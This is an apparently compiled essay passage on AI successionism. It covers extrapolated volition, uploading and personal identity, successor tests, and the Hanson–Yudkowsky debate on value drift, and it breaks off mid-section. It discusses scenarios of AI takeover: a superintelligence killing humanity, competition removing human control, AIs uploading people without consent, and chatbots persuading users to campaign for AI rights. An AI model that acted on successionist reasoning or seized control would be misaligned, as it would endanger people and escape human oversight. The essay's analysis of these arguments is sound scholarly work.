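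Another reader of Panickssery's post said that his 2010 self would have been horrified by what he had become by 2025. He said he had fought the changes for months but now fully endorsed them, and he expected more of the same kind. His experience counts against assuming that an attachment will survive because people now feel sure of it. However, someone who gradually joined a cult might describe her history in the same way, so a person's later approval does not by itself show that the change was an improvement.

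People can also reject partiality as a universal principle and still be partial in their own lives. A father can accept that his daughter matters no more than any other child and still think that every child should have a parent who treats them as if they mattered more. If reflection leads most people to this view, they will give up the claim that humans are objectively more important but keep much of their care for each other.

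### Which idealised self decides?

Philosophers debated idealised selves well before 2004. According to full-information accounts, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she knew everything relevant, including what living each possible life would be like. David Sobel objected in 1994 that one person may be unable to hold all these experiences in mind and compare them fairly. Someone who has never had any choice in life may enjoy a small freedom enormously, but someone who remembers being free cannot experience it the same way.

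Sobel also suggested that an ideally informed self might see her ordinary life much as a healthy adult would see life after severe brain damage, and might think death was better. Under CEV, if our idealised selves have thoughts and pleasures far beyond ours, they may likewise find existing humans' lives too poor to be worth continuing. One reply is to ask what the idealised self would want for the ordinary person, given her limits. That helps if the idealised self still cares about the ordinary person, but reflection might have changed that.

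In 1995, the philosopher Connie Rosati asked why a fully informed version of a person should have any authority over the original person. To appreciate very different lives from the inside, the informed version would need to take on the traits of the people who live them, and might end up with a quite different character. The original person could reasonably refuse to let someone like that choose for her. She might still take advice from a wiser version of herself who shared her deepest concerns, but then she would already be using those concerns to decide which version to trust.

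The essay *CEV* raises a related objection to Yudkowsky's proposal. Evolution and upbringing have left people with many arbitrary intuitions, and there are astronomically many ways to extrapolate the same minds. Making some intuitions slightly more prominent than others could drastically change the result.

Suppose a woman wants human grandchildren, even though digital ones would be happier. Several kinds of idealisation seem reasonable, but they treat her attachment differently:

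| What the process does | What probably happens to her attachment |
|---|---|
| Corrects her factual mistakes | It survives, unless it depended on a false belief, such as that digital minds feel nothing |
| Requires a general justification for every preference | It fades, unless "people may favour their own" counts as a justification |
| Makes her more the person she wishes she were | It grows if she wants to be more devoted to her family, and fades if she wants to be more impartial |
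| Gives her the experience of many other lives, including digital ones | It could go either way, and she may stop seeing humans as her own kind |
| Keeps her deepest commitments fixed | It survives if this is one of them |

CEV combines several of these processes and asks people how they would like the AI to extrapolate their wishes. But they must answer either as they are now or after some reflection, and the two answers may differ. A woman's choice between a process that preserves her family feelings and one that tests them will probably depend on whether she trusts those feelings.

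In his 2021 essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values*, Joe Carlsmith argues that if only a person's own attitudes settle which idealisation counts, she can't avoid some responsibility for choosing between idealisations by appealing to her idealised self. The question of whether "ideal reflection" favours existing humans may therefore have no single answer, even for one person. This weakens the hope that reflection would prove humans worth keeping, but it also means that successionists can't simply assume our wiser selves would agree with them.

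### Would people's reflections agree?

Forethought doubts that reflection would lead people with different starting points to the same view. People may agree about values now partly because they have reflected so little, just as two people who each walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. Advanced technology could widen the differences, since some people might stay human while others upload themselves and modify their minds in many ways, and their AI advisers might have different training and personalities.

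If there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, reflective people are more likely to reach the same beliefs. But Forethought expects these truths to seem strange or even alien to most people, who might then ignore them or avoid learning them. If there are no such truths, Forethought sees little reason for people to agree exactly. They would have to decide how to resolve conflicts between their intuitions, how much simplicity matters in a moral theory, and how far they are willing to move from their original views.

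Many people might not act on the results of open-ended reflection even if they had them. Forethought suspects most people would reject the idea as confusing, expect to keep their present views, or see their idealised selves as undesirable aliens. Others would let their AI advisers reason only from fixed starting beliefs, such as an overwhelming concern for the interests of biological humans. That would protect existing humans very well, but it would rule out any discovery that the concern was a mistake.

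Under Yudkowsky's original rules, disagreement could protect existing humans. If half of humanity came to favour replacement and the other half still strongly opposed it, the AI would have no coherent wish to carry out. Blocking an action is easier than agreeing on one, so a determined minority might be enough to save everyone. But if a strong majority could rewrite the rules, the minority would lose this protection.

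### A compromise that leaves room for humans

People who disagree after reflection can still trade. Forethought illustrates this kind of moral trade with a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he could buy most of the coins because their owners would rather have his money. Similarly, people who badly want a human future could get most of what they want if others care much less about the particular resources it needs.

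In Forethought's main example, most people would be content with a fairly familiar utopia, while a minority are total utilitarians. The first group gets the Milky Way and the second gets every other galaxy within reach. Each group gets a future close to the best possible by its own standards. Forethought also notes that some groups may value the resources of our own solar system more than those of distant galaxies, so the arrangement also suits people attached to Earth.

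A deal of this kind protects existing humans without requiring everyone to value them. It is more plausible than universal agreement, but several things could prevent it. The first is unequal power. CEV takes everyone's wishes as input, whereas trade depends on what each side controls. If only a few people had power and none of them cared whether humanity continued, nobody with anything to offer would bargain for it. A ruling majority could also ban a way of life that it didn't value, even if a minority valued it highly.

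Humans could also become useful hostages if others care about them. Forethought describes someone who threatens to mistreat animals to extract resources from a person who loves them. Someone could threaten humans in the same way, and the threat would be more effective if people's attachment to humans were better known. A compromise would therefore need reliable protection against threats as well as a fair division of galaxies.

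Separate territories cannot settle disagreements about what should be allowed anywhere. A reader of Panickssery's post observed that filling one part of the universe with vegans would not make up for filling another with factory farms. If many people came to believe that creating an unenhanced human was child abuse, they would object to a human reserve in the same way. They might let the people already there live out their lives but forbid them to have unenhanced children. The reserve would then protect individuals for a lifetime, or much longer if medicine could stop ageing, while the unenhanced species slowly disappeared.

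Forethought suggests that if people bargained now, many of them could get most of what they want from a modest amount of resources. Once they were very rich and had satisfied their simpler wishes, they might start to want as many galaxies as possible, which would make them harder to satisfy. People who want a secure place for humans therefore have a reason to seek an agreement early. But an early agreement would also fix decisions before people had reflected much, which is one of the things CEV was meant to avoid.

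### What evidence could help?

A survey could measure whether people object to digital minds replacing humans, though not what they would think after ideal reflection. It would be more useful if it asked separately about killing people, sterilising them, and a voluntary decline in which digital minds carry on. Researchers could tell half the participants that the digital minds are conscious and happy, and the other half that nobody knows whether they are. If the objections largely disappeared in the first group, they would seem to depend on doubts about machine consciousness. If they remained strong in that group, attachment to humans or moral rules about how to treat people would be a better explanation.

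Researchers could then give participants the best arguments on both sides, let them discuss the question for several weeks, and ask again. If participants still objected to killing but grew more accepting of voluntary decline, that would suggest that reflection supports protecting living people more than preserving the species. It would also help to test people who already live with advanced AIs, since loyalties formed before meeting a likeable digital person may not last. But a few weeks of discussion is a very small part of the reflection that CEV would involve.

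A rise in support for successionism would also be hard to interpret. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and that ideologies may spread because they relieve this distress by presenting human replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable. If so, support could grow because people want comfort rather than because they have found better arguments. The belief that humans are irreplaceable could spread for the same reason, since it is comforting too. Researchers would need to check whether people changed their minds after hearing new arguments or after a change in their fears.

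Past changes in values are another source of evidence. Forethought cites the World Values Survey, which finds that as societies industrialise and then move towards knowledge-based work, their values generally shift from "traditional" to "secular-rational" and from "survival" to "self-expression". That might suggest that inherited loyalties weaken as people become richer and better educated. But people may adopt these values because modern economies reward them, and an economy that no longer needed human labour might reward different ones. Many past changes also happened because mistreated groups protested, which digital beings who don't yet exist can't do.

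Spending by the very rich gives a rough idea of whether abundance makes people impartial. Forethought puts the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. People who could easily afford to put strangers first mostly don't, so wealth alone seems unlikely to end attachment to oneself and one's family. Their giving is much weaker evidence about the effects of reflection, since a billionaire may have thought no harder about ethics than anyone else.

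Better evidence may have to come from AI. Forethought expects that each person could eventually run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years, with different starting points and methods. If nearly all of them still favoured existing humans, that would be strong evidence that the attachment was more than a passing bias. If the results depended mainly on the method, people would still have to choose a method themselves. They would need to stay alive and in control until then, which is a good reason not to let an AI act on an early result that favoured replacing them.

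## Which successors would count as continuing humanity?

People who kept control long enough to reflect would probably change in the meantime. They might enhance their brains, choose different genes for their children or build machines to help them think. Any of these could produce a successor, meaning a being or population that takes humanity's place. Some successors would seem like a later stage of humanity, and others like something that came after humanity had ended.

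Successors could arise in three main ways. A living person may change, for instance by taking a drug that doubles her memory or by having her brain scanned and run as an upload. Descendants may change, as in the earlier example of parents who redesign their children slightly in each generation. Or engineers may build new minds from scratch, as they now build language models.

| What each route preserves | Living people enhanced or uploaded | Descendants who change over generations | Minds built from scratch |
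|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | Yes, if an upload is the same person | They live out their lives and die | Only if the new minds leave them alone |
| The species | Not once everyone has changed enough | It slowly becomes another species | Only if humans live on alongside |
| Descent from humans | Yes | Yes | No, unless building counts as parenthood |
| Humanlike values | At first, because the same minds hold them | If parents pass them on | If the builders manage to put them in |

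The claim that uploading preserves people is the most disputed entry. If it is false, an AI that uploaded everyone overnight would have killed ten billion people.

### Does an upload preserve the person?

Derek Parfit gave the best-known defence of a psychological view of personal identity in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a machine on Earth that destroys his body while recording the exact state of every cell. It radios the information to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect copy out of new matter. The man on Mars remembers Parfit's childhood, loves the same people and means to finish the same book.

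Parfit argues that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, and that a scanner and a radio signal can carry them as well as a brain can. Connectedness consists of direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief. It is strong if at least half as many connections hold between a person and someone at an earlier time as hold over an ordinary day in almost anyone's life. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, so a woman of 80 can be continuous with herself at eight even if she remembers nothing from that age.

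Over a long life, a person can keep psychological continuity while losing most of their psychological connectedness to their earlier self. Suppose a woman loses 5% of her remaining connections to her present self every year. After 14 years she has 49% of them, and after a century 0.6%, although she is always closely connected to who she was the year before. Parfit thought connectedness mattered as well as continuity. If he was right, the people who Yudkowsky hopes will grow into Minds could fade out almost completely without anyone dying.

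Many people's first worry about the man on Mars is that he is made of different atoms. Yudkowsky responds to it in *Identity Isn't in Specific Atoms* and *Timeless Identity*, two essays from his 2008 series on quantum physics. He argues that in physics there is no such thing as this particular electron as opposed to that one.

An experiment with light shows what he means. Two identical photons reach a half-silvered mirror at the same moment from opposite sides. They leave on opposite sides if both pass through or both bounce off. Quantum theory gives each photon a number called an amplitude for each possibility, here 1/√2 for passing through and i/√2 for bouncing off, where i² = −1. Multiplying the two photons' amplitudes gives 1/2 for both passing through and −1/2 for both bouncing off. If the photons carried hidden labels, these would be different outcomes, and the photons would leave on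 opposite sides half the time. Without labels they are the same outcome, so the amplitudes add up to zero and the photons always leave on the same side. Physicists confirmed the effect in 1987.

If particles have no labels, the man on Mars isn't missing Parfit's original atoms in any physical sense. Yudkowsky identifies a person with the pattern of the brain and the way each of its states causes the next, and an accurate upload could continue both. But the argument doesn't show that a person and her exact copy are one person. Two electrons are still two even without labels. A woman and her copy would also be two, and they would start having different thoughts as soon as they looked around.

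### What if there are two of her?

In the 1950s, Bernard Williams used duplicates to argue against psychological accounts of identity. If a man turned up today with all of Guy Fawkes's memories, the man's brother could have them too. They can't both be Guy Fawkes, because they would then be the same man, and neither has the better claim.

Parfit accepts the logic but draws a different conclusion. He imagines that surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body, and that two people wake up with his memories and character. He can't be identical to both. Yet he would have survived if only one of the operations had worked, and it would be odd to say that he died because both did. He concludes that people can have what matters in survival without being identical to anyone who survives.

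On this view, a duplicate continues the person it copies, but no one else. Suppose an AI uploads one kind and clever volunteer, makes ten billion copies of her and lets everyone else die. The new population would have humanlike values, and its members would soon differ enough to become friends, but each would continue only the volunteer.

A mind that merely resembles someone continues that person even less. Suppose engineers train a chatbot on a dead woman's letters until her friends can't tell its replies from hers. Some of what it says comes from her, but it knows nothing she left out of the letters, so few of the psychological connections Parfit describes hold. If a being in another galaxy had all her memories by coincidence, it would have no causal link to her, and neither Parfit nor Yudkowsky would count it as her survival. Someone who accepted such a being in her place would care about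 her qualities rather than about her.

### The objection that the copy is someone else

Parfit also describes a newer scanner that doesn't destroy the original body. In this case, he talks to his copy on Mars and learns that the scan has damaged his heart and he will die within days. The copy promises to look after his family and finish his book. Most people in his position would be glad of the promise but would still be terrified of dying.

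That reaction supports the main objection to uploading. The man on Mars is the same whether or not the machine on Earth destroys the original body, so if he is someone else when Parfit is alive to talk to him, he is also someone else when Parfit is dead. Uploading that destroys the brain would then kill the person and create a replacement with the same memories. Philosophers who think people are living organisms reach the same conclusion more directly, because a radio signal can't carry an organism.

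Parfit replies that dying with a copy is about as good as ordinary survival, because ordinary survival also lacks the extra element that people think the copy would be missing. He admitted that he found this hard to keep believing. The objection is strong enough that nobody should be certain an upload would be the same person, though it has not refuted Parfit's view.

A person can make a sensible choice about uploading without settling whether the upload would be the same person. Suppose a woman is 70% confident that an upload would be her, and expects 40 more years in her body or 10,000 as an upload. Uploading now gives her an expected 7,000 years. Waiting until her body is about to fail gives her 7,040, so she gains nothing by hurrying unless an accident might destroy her brain first. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,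 has signed up with a company called Nectome to digitise his brain if he dies before superintelligence arrives. His plan also puts off uploading until the end of his life.

An AI that uploaded everyone without asking would impose a risk of death on people who would refuse it. If the AI were 70% confident that people survive uploading, uploading ten billion people would mean an expected three billion deaths.

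### What the definitions decide in advance

Writers on existential risk seldom need to argue about which successors count, because their definitions already settle much of the question. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that "threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Bostrom also defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life. A paperclip maximizer that killed everyone would not have ended such life, because it would itself be an instance of it. That outcome would still be an existential catastrophe, but only because it would destroy the potential for desirable development. Under this definition, whether the loss of humans is a catastrophe therefore depends on what counts as desirable.

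Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Although "humanity" seems to refer to people, Ord adds that the word should include any "new kinds of moral agents" we give rise to, so a civilisation of decent machines would qualify. His definition is still narrower than Bostrom's phrase, because it excludes a paperclip maximizer, which is unmoved by moral reasons, and hedonium, which has no thoughts about them.

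Ord says that trillions of years lie ahead of "us", but *The End Is Only the Beginning*, in The American Scholar, questions that word. Human minds can think only so deeply, and bodies that need oxygen, water and food can't reach other galaxies, so most of the future Ord describes would have to belong to beings quite unlike his readers.

These definitions work well for counting the ways a good future could be lost, but they mislead readers who take a figure for existential risk as the chance that everyone will die. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AIs kill everyone this century, and that in a fifth of those cases they go on to build a splendid civilisation of moral agents. The probability of human extinction is then 10%, but the probability of existential catastrophe could be only 8%, because the definitions may not count the cases in which AIs kill everyone and then build such a civilisation.

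### Tests for an acceptable successor

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists qualities he hopes a successor would have, beginning with consciousness. Anything clever enough to outcompete humans may be conscious, but he fears that only a few kinds of useful information processing are. He would also be more willing to accept AIs that were clearly distinct individuals. Companies already run millions of copies of a chatbot at once, but a society of such copies might be more like a hive mind than a nation.

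Alexander's list also includes art, philosophy and curiosity. Even a paperclip maximizer has a reason to study physics, but it may have no use for music, which he suspects is a by-product of how human brains happen to work.

Including individuality among these goods makes more sense if value is complex. One enormous mind could be both conscious and curious, but friendship needs at least two minds, and so does almost everything Yudkowsky says about other people in Fun Theory.

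Some people hope to avoid choosing a successor by merging with AI. Alexander doubts that this will happen by default, since people have not merged with their swords, cars or laptops. A real merger would rewire so much of the brain that it might no longer be the same person's brain. Merged humans also might not stay competitive with AI for long. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, grandmasters working with chess programs could beat programs alone, but the human partner now adds nothing.

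Panickssery's condition is about how a successor comes to exist. Each generation must endorse the next and give rise to it, and there must be no particular moment when a generation is replaced. She compares this to chimpanzees evolving into humans, and contrasts it with a case where chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over.

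She thinks a very fast simulation might also be acceptable if it gave her uploaded family and all their descendants full and equally real lives. The simulation could not skip to the end, because she values each generation for itself. She is unsure whether she would edit her genes one at a time until she became her own remote descendant, but she leans towards doing it if she could reflect on every step.

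The AI market researcher Daniel Faggella defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. In a talk described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it, and said an AI might carry the flame much further.

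The three tests disagree about some fairly simple cases:

| Possible successor | Alexander | Panickssery | Faggella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate uploads of people who asked for it | Yes, if they are conscious | Perhaps | Only if they become far more capable |
| Remote descendants who care only about copying themselves, after each generation approved the next | No | Yes | No |
| Kind, curious machines, after humans chose to die out | Yes | No | Yes, if they are wise enough |
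| One conscious and very wise mind that seized power by force | No | No | Possibly |

Panickssery's test protects human descent but puts almost no limit on how far descendants' values may drift, because each generation judges only one step of the change. Alexander's test would exclude descendants who care about nothing, but it would allow the human line to end.

Faggella's test depends on who "you" are, but it doesn't specify whose answer counts. A few enthusiasts might gladly hand over the future while everyone else objected. One reader of Panickssery's post proposed a more personal version, in which he would first have to meet the successors and find that they delighted him the way a child at play does. That would rule out most machines anyone can describe today, but a machine built to be lovable could pass without deserving to.

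### Successionism in 2025 and 2026

Faggella gave his talk in September 2025 at an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel, who attended, says the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

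The guests disagreed about the successor. Some were transhumanists who wanted an upgraded humanity to continue, and others wanted descendants that left humanity behind. A biologist hoped AI would work out how to merge with humans, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company did not mind if no humans survived. He said the human spirit would in some sense live on because the AIs had been trained on human writing.

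The researcher's idea is a much larger version of the chatbot trained on a dead woman's letters. Training on human text may pass on knowledge and perhaps some values, but it does not preserve the people who wrote the text.

Torres thinks the word "successionism" hides how widely people in Silicon Valley accept the end of the species. Many who object to machines built from scratch taking over still want posthumans to do so, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves. Torres separates a "coexistence view", in which biological humans live alongside posthumans, from a "replacement view". Torres considers coexistence implausible because posthumans would see humans as useless and in the way.

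The distinction is useful, but the prediction is too confident. It assumes that posthumans would value humans only for their usefulness, whereas people who want coexistence hope to build or become beings who don't. Torres also quotes Yudkowsky as having once asked whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways", though the words that follow, "to keep around", are Torres's own. Still, the question fits Fun Theory's requirement that lives keep improving.

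The most eminent successionist is probably Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the Turing Award in 2025. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he argued that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
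3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton's argument does not show that machines built from scratch will take power, because he says it will pass to AIs "or to AI-enabled, augmented humans". His conclusion is also a prediction, and something can be inevitable without being good. Sutton accepts that some outcomes would be better than others, but he encourages people to be positive. He regards the change from self-copying beings to designed ones as one of the great stages of the universe, and he says "It's our choice" whether to see AIs as our offspring or to be horrified by them.

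Patel agreed with all four steps but did not share the comfort Sutton took from them. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that people would worry about handing power to their own children's generation if it were a generation of Nazis. If kinship is a matter of choice, calling an AI a child is no evidence of how it will behave. Patel suggested giving AIs sound values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubted that everyone could agree on any values but said that change should be voluntary.

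That condition is hard to reconcile with some of his other remarks. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a Wall Street Journal article whose author asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. He began his answer by saying he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Many of his opponents could agree, because their objection to wiping out humanity has nothing to do with DNA.

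Committed successionists seem to be rare. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as saying that they are few but hold "stations of great influence". Resignation may be more common than enthusiasm. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes someone at a big AI lab who expects a superintelligence to rule people permanently and doesn't want this, but prefers it to everyone dying. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives only its author's views, explains how AI could take control without anyone wanting it to. If human managers only slow a company down, competition will push owners to remove them, and humans will lose control of the economy one company at a time.

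Humans could hand over control to AIs without disappearing. One critic distinguishes successionists who want AIs to control the world from those who would be content if only AIs were left to experience it. The man Teslo met expects AIs to take control but dreads the loss of human lives. Under a benevolent AI ruler, people, the species and their descendants could all continue, though they would have little say in what happened to them.

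### Why the idea spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit traces successionism to distress about AI, which he thinks is strongest among the people closest to building it. Many of them know the arguments that AI could be disastrous and speed it up anyway, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to see themselves as a hero. They may also grieve at becoming obsolete or want to be on the winning side. Successionism lets them see themselves as parents of something greater.

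Kulveit thinks the ideology can form from ideas and feelings people already have. Disgust at human cruelty makes the loss of humans seem less bad. The history of extending moral concern to excluded groups makes a preference for humans look like bigotry, and calling AIs our "mind children" makes it seem natural for them to take over from us. AIs may also spread the idea, since a chatbot that persuades users it is conscious may win their protection.

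A commenter objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. The objection is fair, because Kulveit could be entirely correct about why people believe in successionism without showing whether they are right.

Kulveit offers some direct arguments in an appendix. Successionists often defend the modest claim that some future succession might be good, then act as if they had shown that the succession now under way is good. Humans could become much wiser, individually and together, before making such a decision. An AI's skill at persuading people that it deserves to inherit the world is not evidence of moral insight, and some versions of ChatGPT have already persuaded users to campaign for AI rights.

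### Where successionists and complexity theorists part

Soares and Yudkowsky agree with successionists more than the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests. On the book's website, they call a future locked into the values of 21st-century humans "outright dystopian". Both sides want the future to contain minds greater than ours. Most successionists also seem to want those minds to be conscious, although some are more confident than others that this will happen without special effort.

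The main disagreement is about what the first superintelligence would do. Soares and Yudkowsky describe a cosmic version of the paradox of tolerance. Someone who loves variety may want to welcome minds with every kind of goal, but most possible minds don't care about variety, and a powerful one could prevent any others from existing. They would be happy for a diverse civilisation to create a few such minds later, under guard, but they object to giving one absolute power at the start. Complexity of value explains why intelligence alone would not make a successor worthy.

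The two sides also describe their standards differently. Sutton invites people to take "the point of view of the universe", and Faggella prefers "cosmic questions" to questions about human chromosomes. Soares and Yudkowsky use a standard that comes from human minds, and Samuel agrees in Vox that value is always value to someone. But a standard that comes from human minds need not favour humans, as the comparison with the machine world showed.

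The critic who separates control from experience imagines a "forest successionist" who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that have more of whatever visitors like. Every time a visitor names something missing, he promises to add it. The story is a good argument against the successionist for the same reason that Arbital's dialogue about happiness is a good argument against a simple specification. But a reader described a better replacement, a living forest with redwood-sized trees, glowing mushrooms, plenty of bears that never attack anyone, and no ticks. The reader values variety, so he would not want it to replace every forest, but he would gladly see it replace some of the poorer ones.

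The complexity-of-value view gives people good reason to reject successors that lack much of what humans value, but much less reason to reject successors that realize those values more fully than humans do. Someone who would still prefer that humanity continue has to explain why humans in particular matter to her, or appeal to the interests of the people who would be replaced.

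## Is it consistent to accept changed values in descendants but not in AIs?

In 2022 Soares wrote that he wants future children to have "values and goals that would make me boggle", as children have always made their parents boggle. He also expects a hastily built superintelligence with unfamiliar goals to ruin the universe. In both futures, the minds in charge want things that people alive today would not understand, so anyone who welcomes the first future and dreads the second needs to explain how they differ.

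Hanson (2025) doubts that Soares and Yudkowsky have done so. He wrote his essay, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, after spending a day reading their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Hanson's charge

Hanson sums up the book's argument roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection or training tells people little about what a mind will want in new conditions. It would have been very hard to predict, for example, that humans would like ice cream or the artificial sweetener sucralose.
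2. People therefore can't predict what today's AIs will want once they are far more powerful.
3. To achieve most of the things they could want, powerful AIs will kill everyone.
4. Minds that feel joy, or have value in any other way, are rare, so training is unlikely to produce them.

Hanson objects that all of this applies equally to human descendants, because selection and culture will also change what they want in ways nobody can predict. However future creatures are divided into a small "us" and a big "them", the same reasoning implies that "they" will kill "us", so people now should prevent "them" from ever existing. It also implies that neither group will feel any joy, so it hardly matters which one wins. Few people believe this about their own great-great-grandchildren, so Hanson concludes that the argument proves far too much.

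He thinks it goes wrong in three places: joy is probably common among minds, training gives at least some guide to what a mind will want later, and people may have a long time to watch how AIs behave and reward the behaviour they like, instead of losing all influence at the start.

A reader replied that the book says only that details are unpredictable. Someone who knew what early humans needed to eat might have predicted that they would love bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but would not have predicted ice cream. Hanson answered that if people can predict the broad features of a mind's values, they can build AIs with broad features they like. People who think value is fragile will not find that reassuring, because an AI that wanted something broadly like friendship might leave out whatever makes friendship worth having. But they have to explain why a broad resemblance is good enough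 in great-grandchildren, who won't share all the details either.

Readers of an EA Forum copy of Hanson's review also disagreed about how much anyone could have predicted. Falk Lieder thought the taste for ice cream was predictable, because animals evolve rough detectors for useful things such as calories, and something new can set those detectors off. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have derived poetry, chess or monasticism from natural selection. His examples suggest that evolved minds end up wanting surprising things, but many people are glad to have them, so a surprising goal is not always bad.

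### Hanson's earlier debates

Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about AI for years, and their arguments fill a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI suddenly becoming vastly more capable.

An exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan shows how little weight Hanson gives to biology. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy of uploads, which he calls "ems". On Econlib (2016), Caplan published the scores Hanson gave three futures on a scale from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). Hanson gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI and eventually die out naturally, and 5 to one that reaches the age of ems. If biological humans die out a year after that, the score falls to 4.9.

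So reaching the age of ems adds 3 points, and losing every biological human subtracts a tenth of a point. Caplan wrote that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that infinitely many ems would not make up for it. Hanson replied that a tenth of a point is a huge harm if the future as a whole has huge value. He also accused Caplan of believing that only creatures made of certain atoms can be conscious or matter morally. But someone can believe ems are fully conscious and still think the death of everyone she knows is worse than a 2% loss.

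The dispute with Caplan was about the worth of uploads. Hanson discussed changes in values in a later series of recorded conversations, which Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. In one, the AI researcher Katja Grace worries that most of the future will go to value systems that produce nothing she considers good. Hanson answers that human values have already changed enormously, on gender, family, work and religion, and would keep changing without AI.

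Grace suggests that a core of values, such as enjoying one's experiences, has stayed much the same. Hanson says the ancients cared much less about happiness than people do now. He adds that people can't reliably tell which of their goals are basic, such as whether they want profits in order to be liked or the reverse.

Hanson then asks how general a value has to be before its loss matters. Someone might accept the loss of a favourite song if people still liked hip hop, and the loss of hip hop if people still liked music. She might even accept the loss of music if people enjoyed something else that was complex and difficult and left room for skill. Hanson knows of no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replies that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value. Her reply is fair, because someone who can't say exactly where she would stop may still be sure that she wouldn't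 accept a future of paperclips. But it doesn't establish how much change in her descendants would be too much.

Grace's firmest objection is about consciousness. She would dislike a world in which unconscious processes merely made a number go up, even if they behaved just like people enjoying themselves. Hanson thinks that engineers could cheaply add experience to AIs and that buyers would pay at least 5% more for a conscious assistant. Grace suspects that buyers might prefer an assistant that felt nothing, in which case the market would remove consciousness, which she cares about most.

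Hanson fears that humanity will coordinate to prevent change, stay in the solar system and slowly decay. He would rather see descendants with very different values fill the nearest million galaxies.

### The engine comparison

A commenter on Hanson's 2025 review defends the book. This is evidently Yudkowsky or Soares, because Hanson's reply refers to "your book", and the talk of fun and eudaimonia suggests Yudkowsky. The commenter argues that fun and eudaimonia can last only if fun-loving beings choose to make other fun-loving beings. In the commenter's analogy, most ways of banging iron together do not make a good engine. Someone who understands engines can improve a good one, the commenter adds, but random changes to the blueprint will certainly ruin it.

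This reply distinguishes changes that informed and well-meaning people choose from changes that nobody directs. The distinction also applies to human descendants, who could lose everything that matters if their values drifted. Anyone who gives this reply therefore accepts part of the conclusion that Hanson considered absurd.

Hanson asked in return whether it would be any easier to make informed changes of this kind in human descendants than in AIs. He has some support from a passage he quotes from the book, according to which a machine could feel joy "if we carefully crafted it to have that ability". If so, the argument is against making any mind carelessly, whether biological or artificial.

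Yudkowsky could answer that children inherit brains that can feel joy, even though nobody knows how to design that ability, whereas the makers of an AI have to start from scratch. This difference is real for now, but it will shrink if engineers learn how minds work or copy existing brains, or if parents start to redesign their children's brains.

Human history fits poorly with the engine comparison. According to Lantz, Hanson thinks values change mainly because some cultures survive and spread while others do not, and that arguments have little effect. If so, nobody has steered human values very much, yet people still love their friends and enjoy music. Another commenter on the review pointed out that hearts have improved over 500 million years without an engineer.

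Selection improved hearts because animals with bad ones died. Bostrom worried that agents who never enjoy themselves might outcompete those who do, in which case selection would not favour joy as it favoured good hearts. The approval of people alive today is also weak evidence that drift is harmless, because drift produced the values they judge it by. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave Hanson a slightly better test by judging a culture other than his own. He would be mostly fine with a galactic civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC. That suggests that four thousand years of drift did not take people outside the range of values they can respect, though it is weak evidence about the next million years.

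### A shared starting point

The engine comparison works best if human descendants inherit something that AIs lack. Some people told Hanson that human desires are much less pliable than AI desires. He replied that culture makes humans quite pliable too. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares think culture matters little compared with DNA.

Soares's 2022 essay explains in more detail why origins might matter. He ranks four futures by how good he expects them to be. In the best, humans solve the problem of giving a superintelligence the right goals. In the second, they never build one. In the third, a random alien species shapes the future to its own goals. In the worst, the future belongs to a misaligned AI, meaning one without the goals people would ideally want. He expects a large drop in value at each step, though he is much less sure that unaided humans would do better than aliens.

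Soares ranks aliens above misaligned AIs because evolution would probably have shaped the aliens somewhat as it shaped humans. Their ancestors would have had to reproduce over many generations, often in societies, and some of the resulting values might overlap with human values. An AI company that trains for intelligence as quickly as possible follows a very different process. He doesn't think that putting AIs in a pen and rewarding them for multiplying would make up for this difference.

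For unaided humans, he also gave rough odds on how good the future would be if no aliens interfered:

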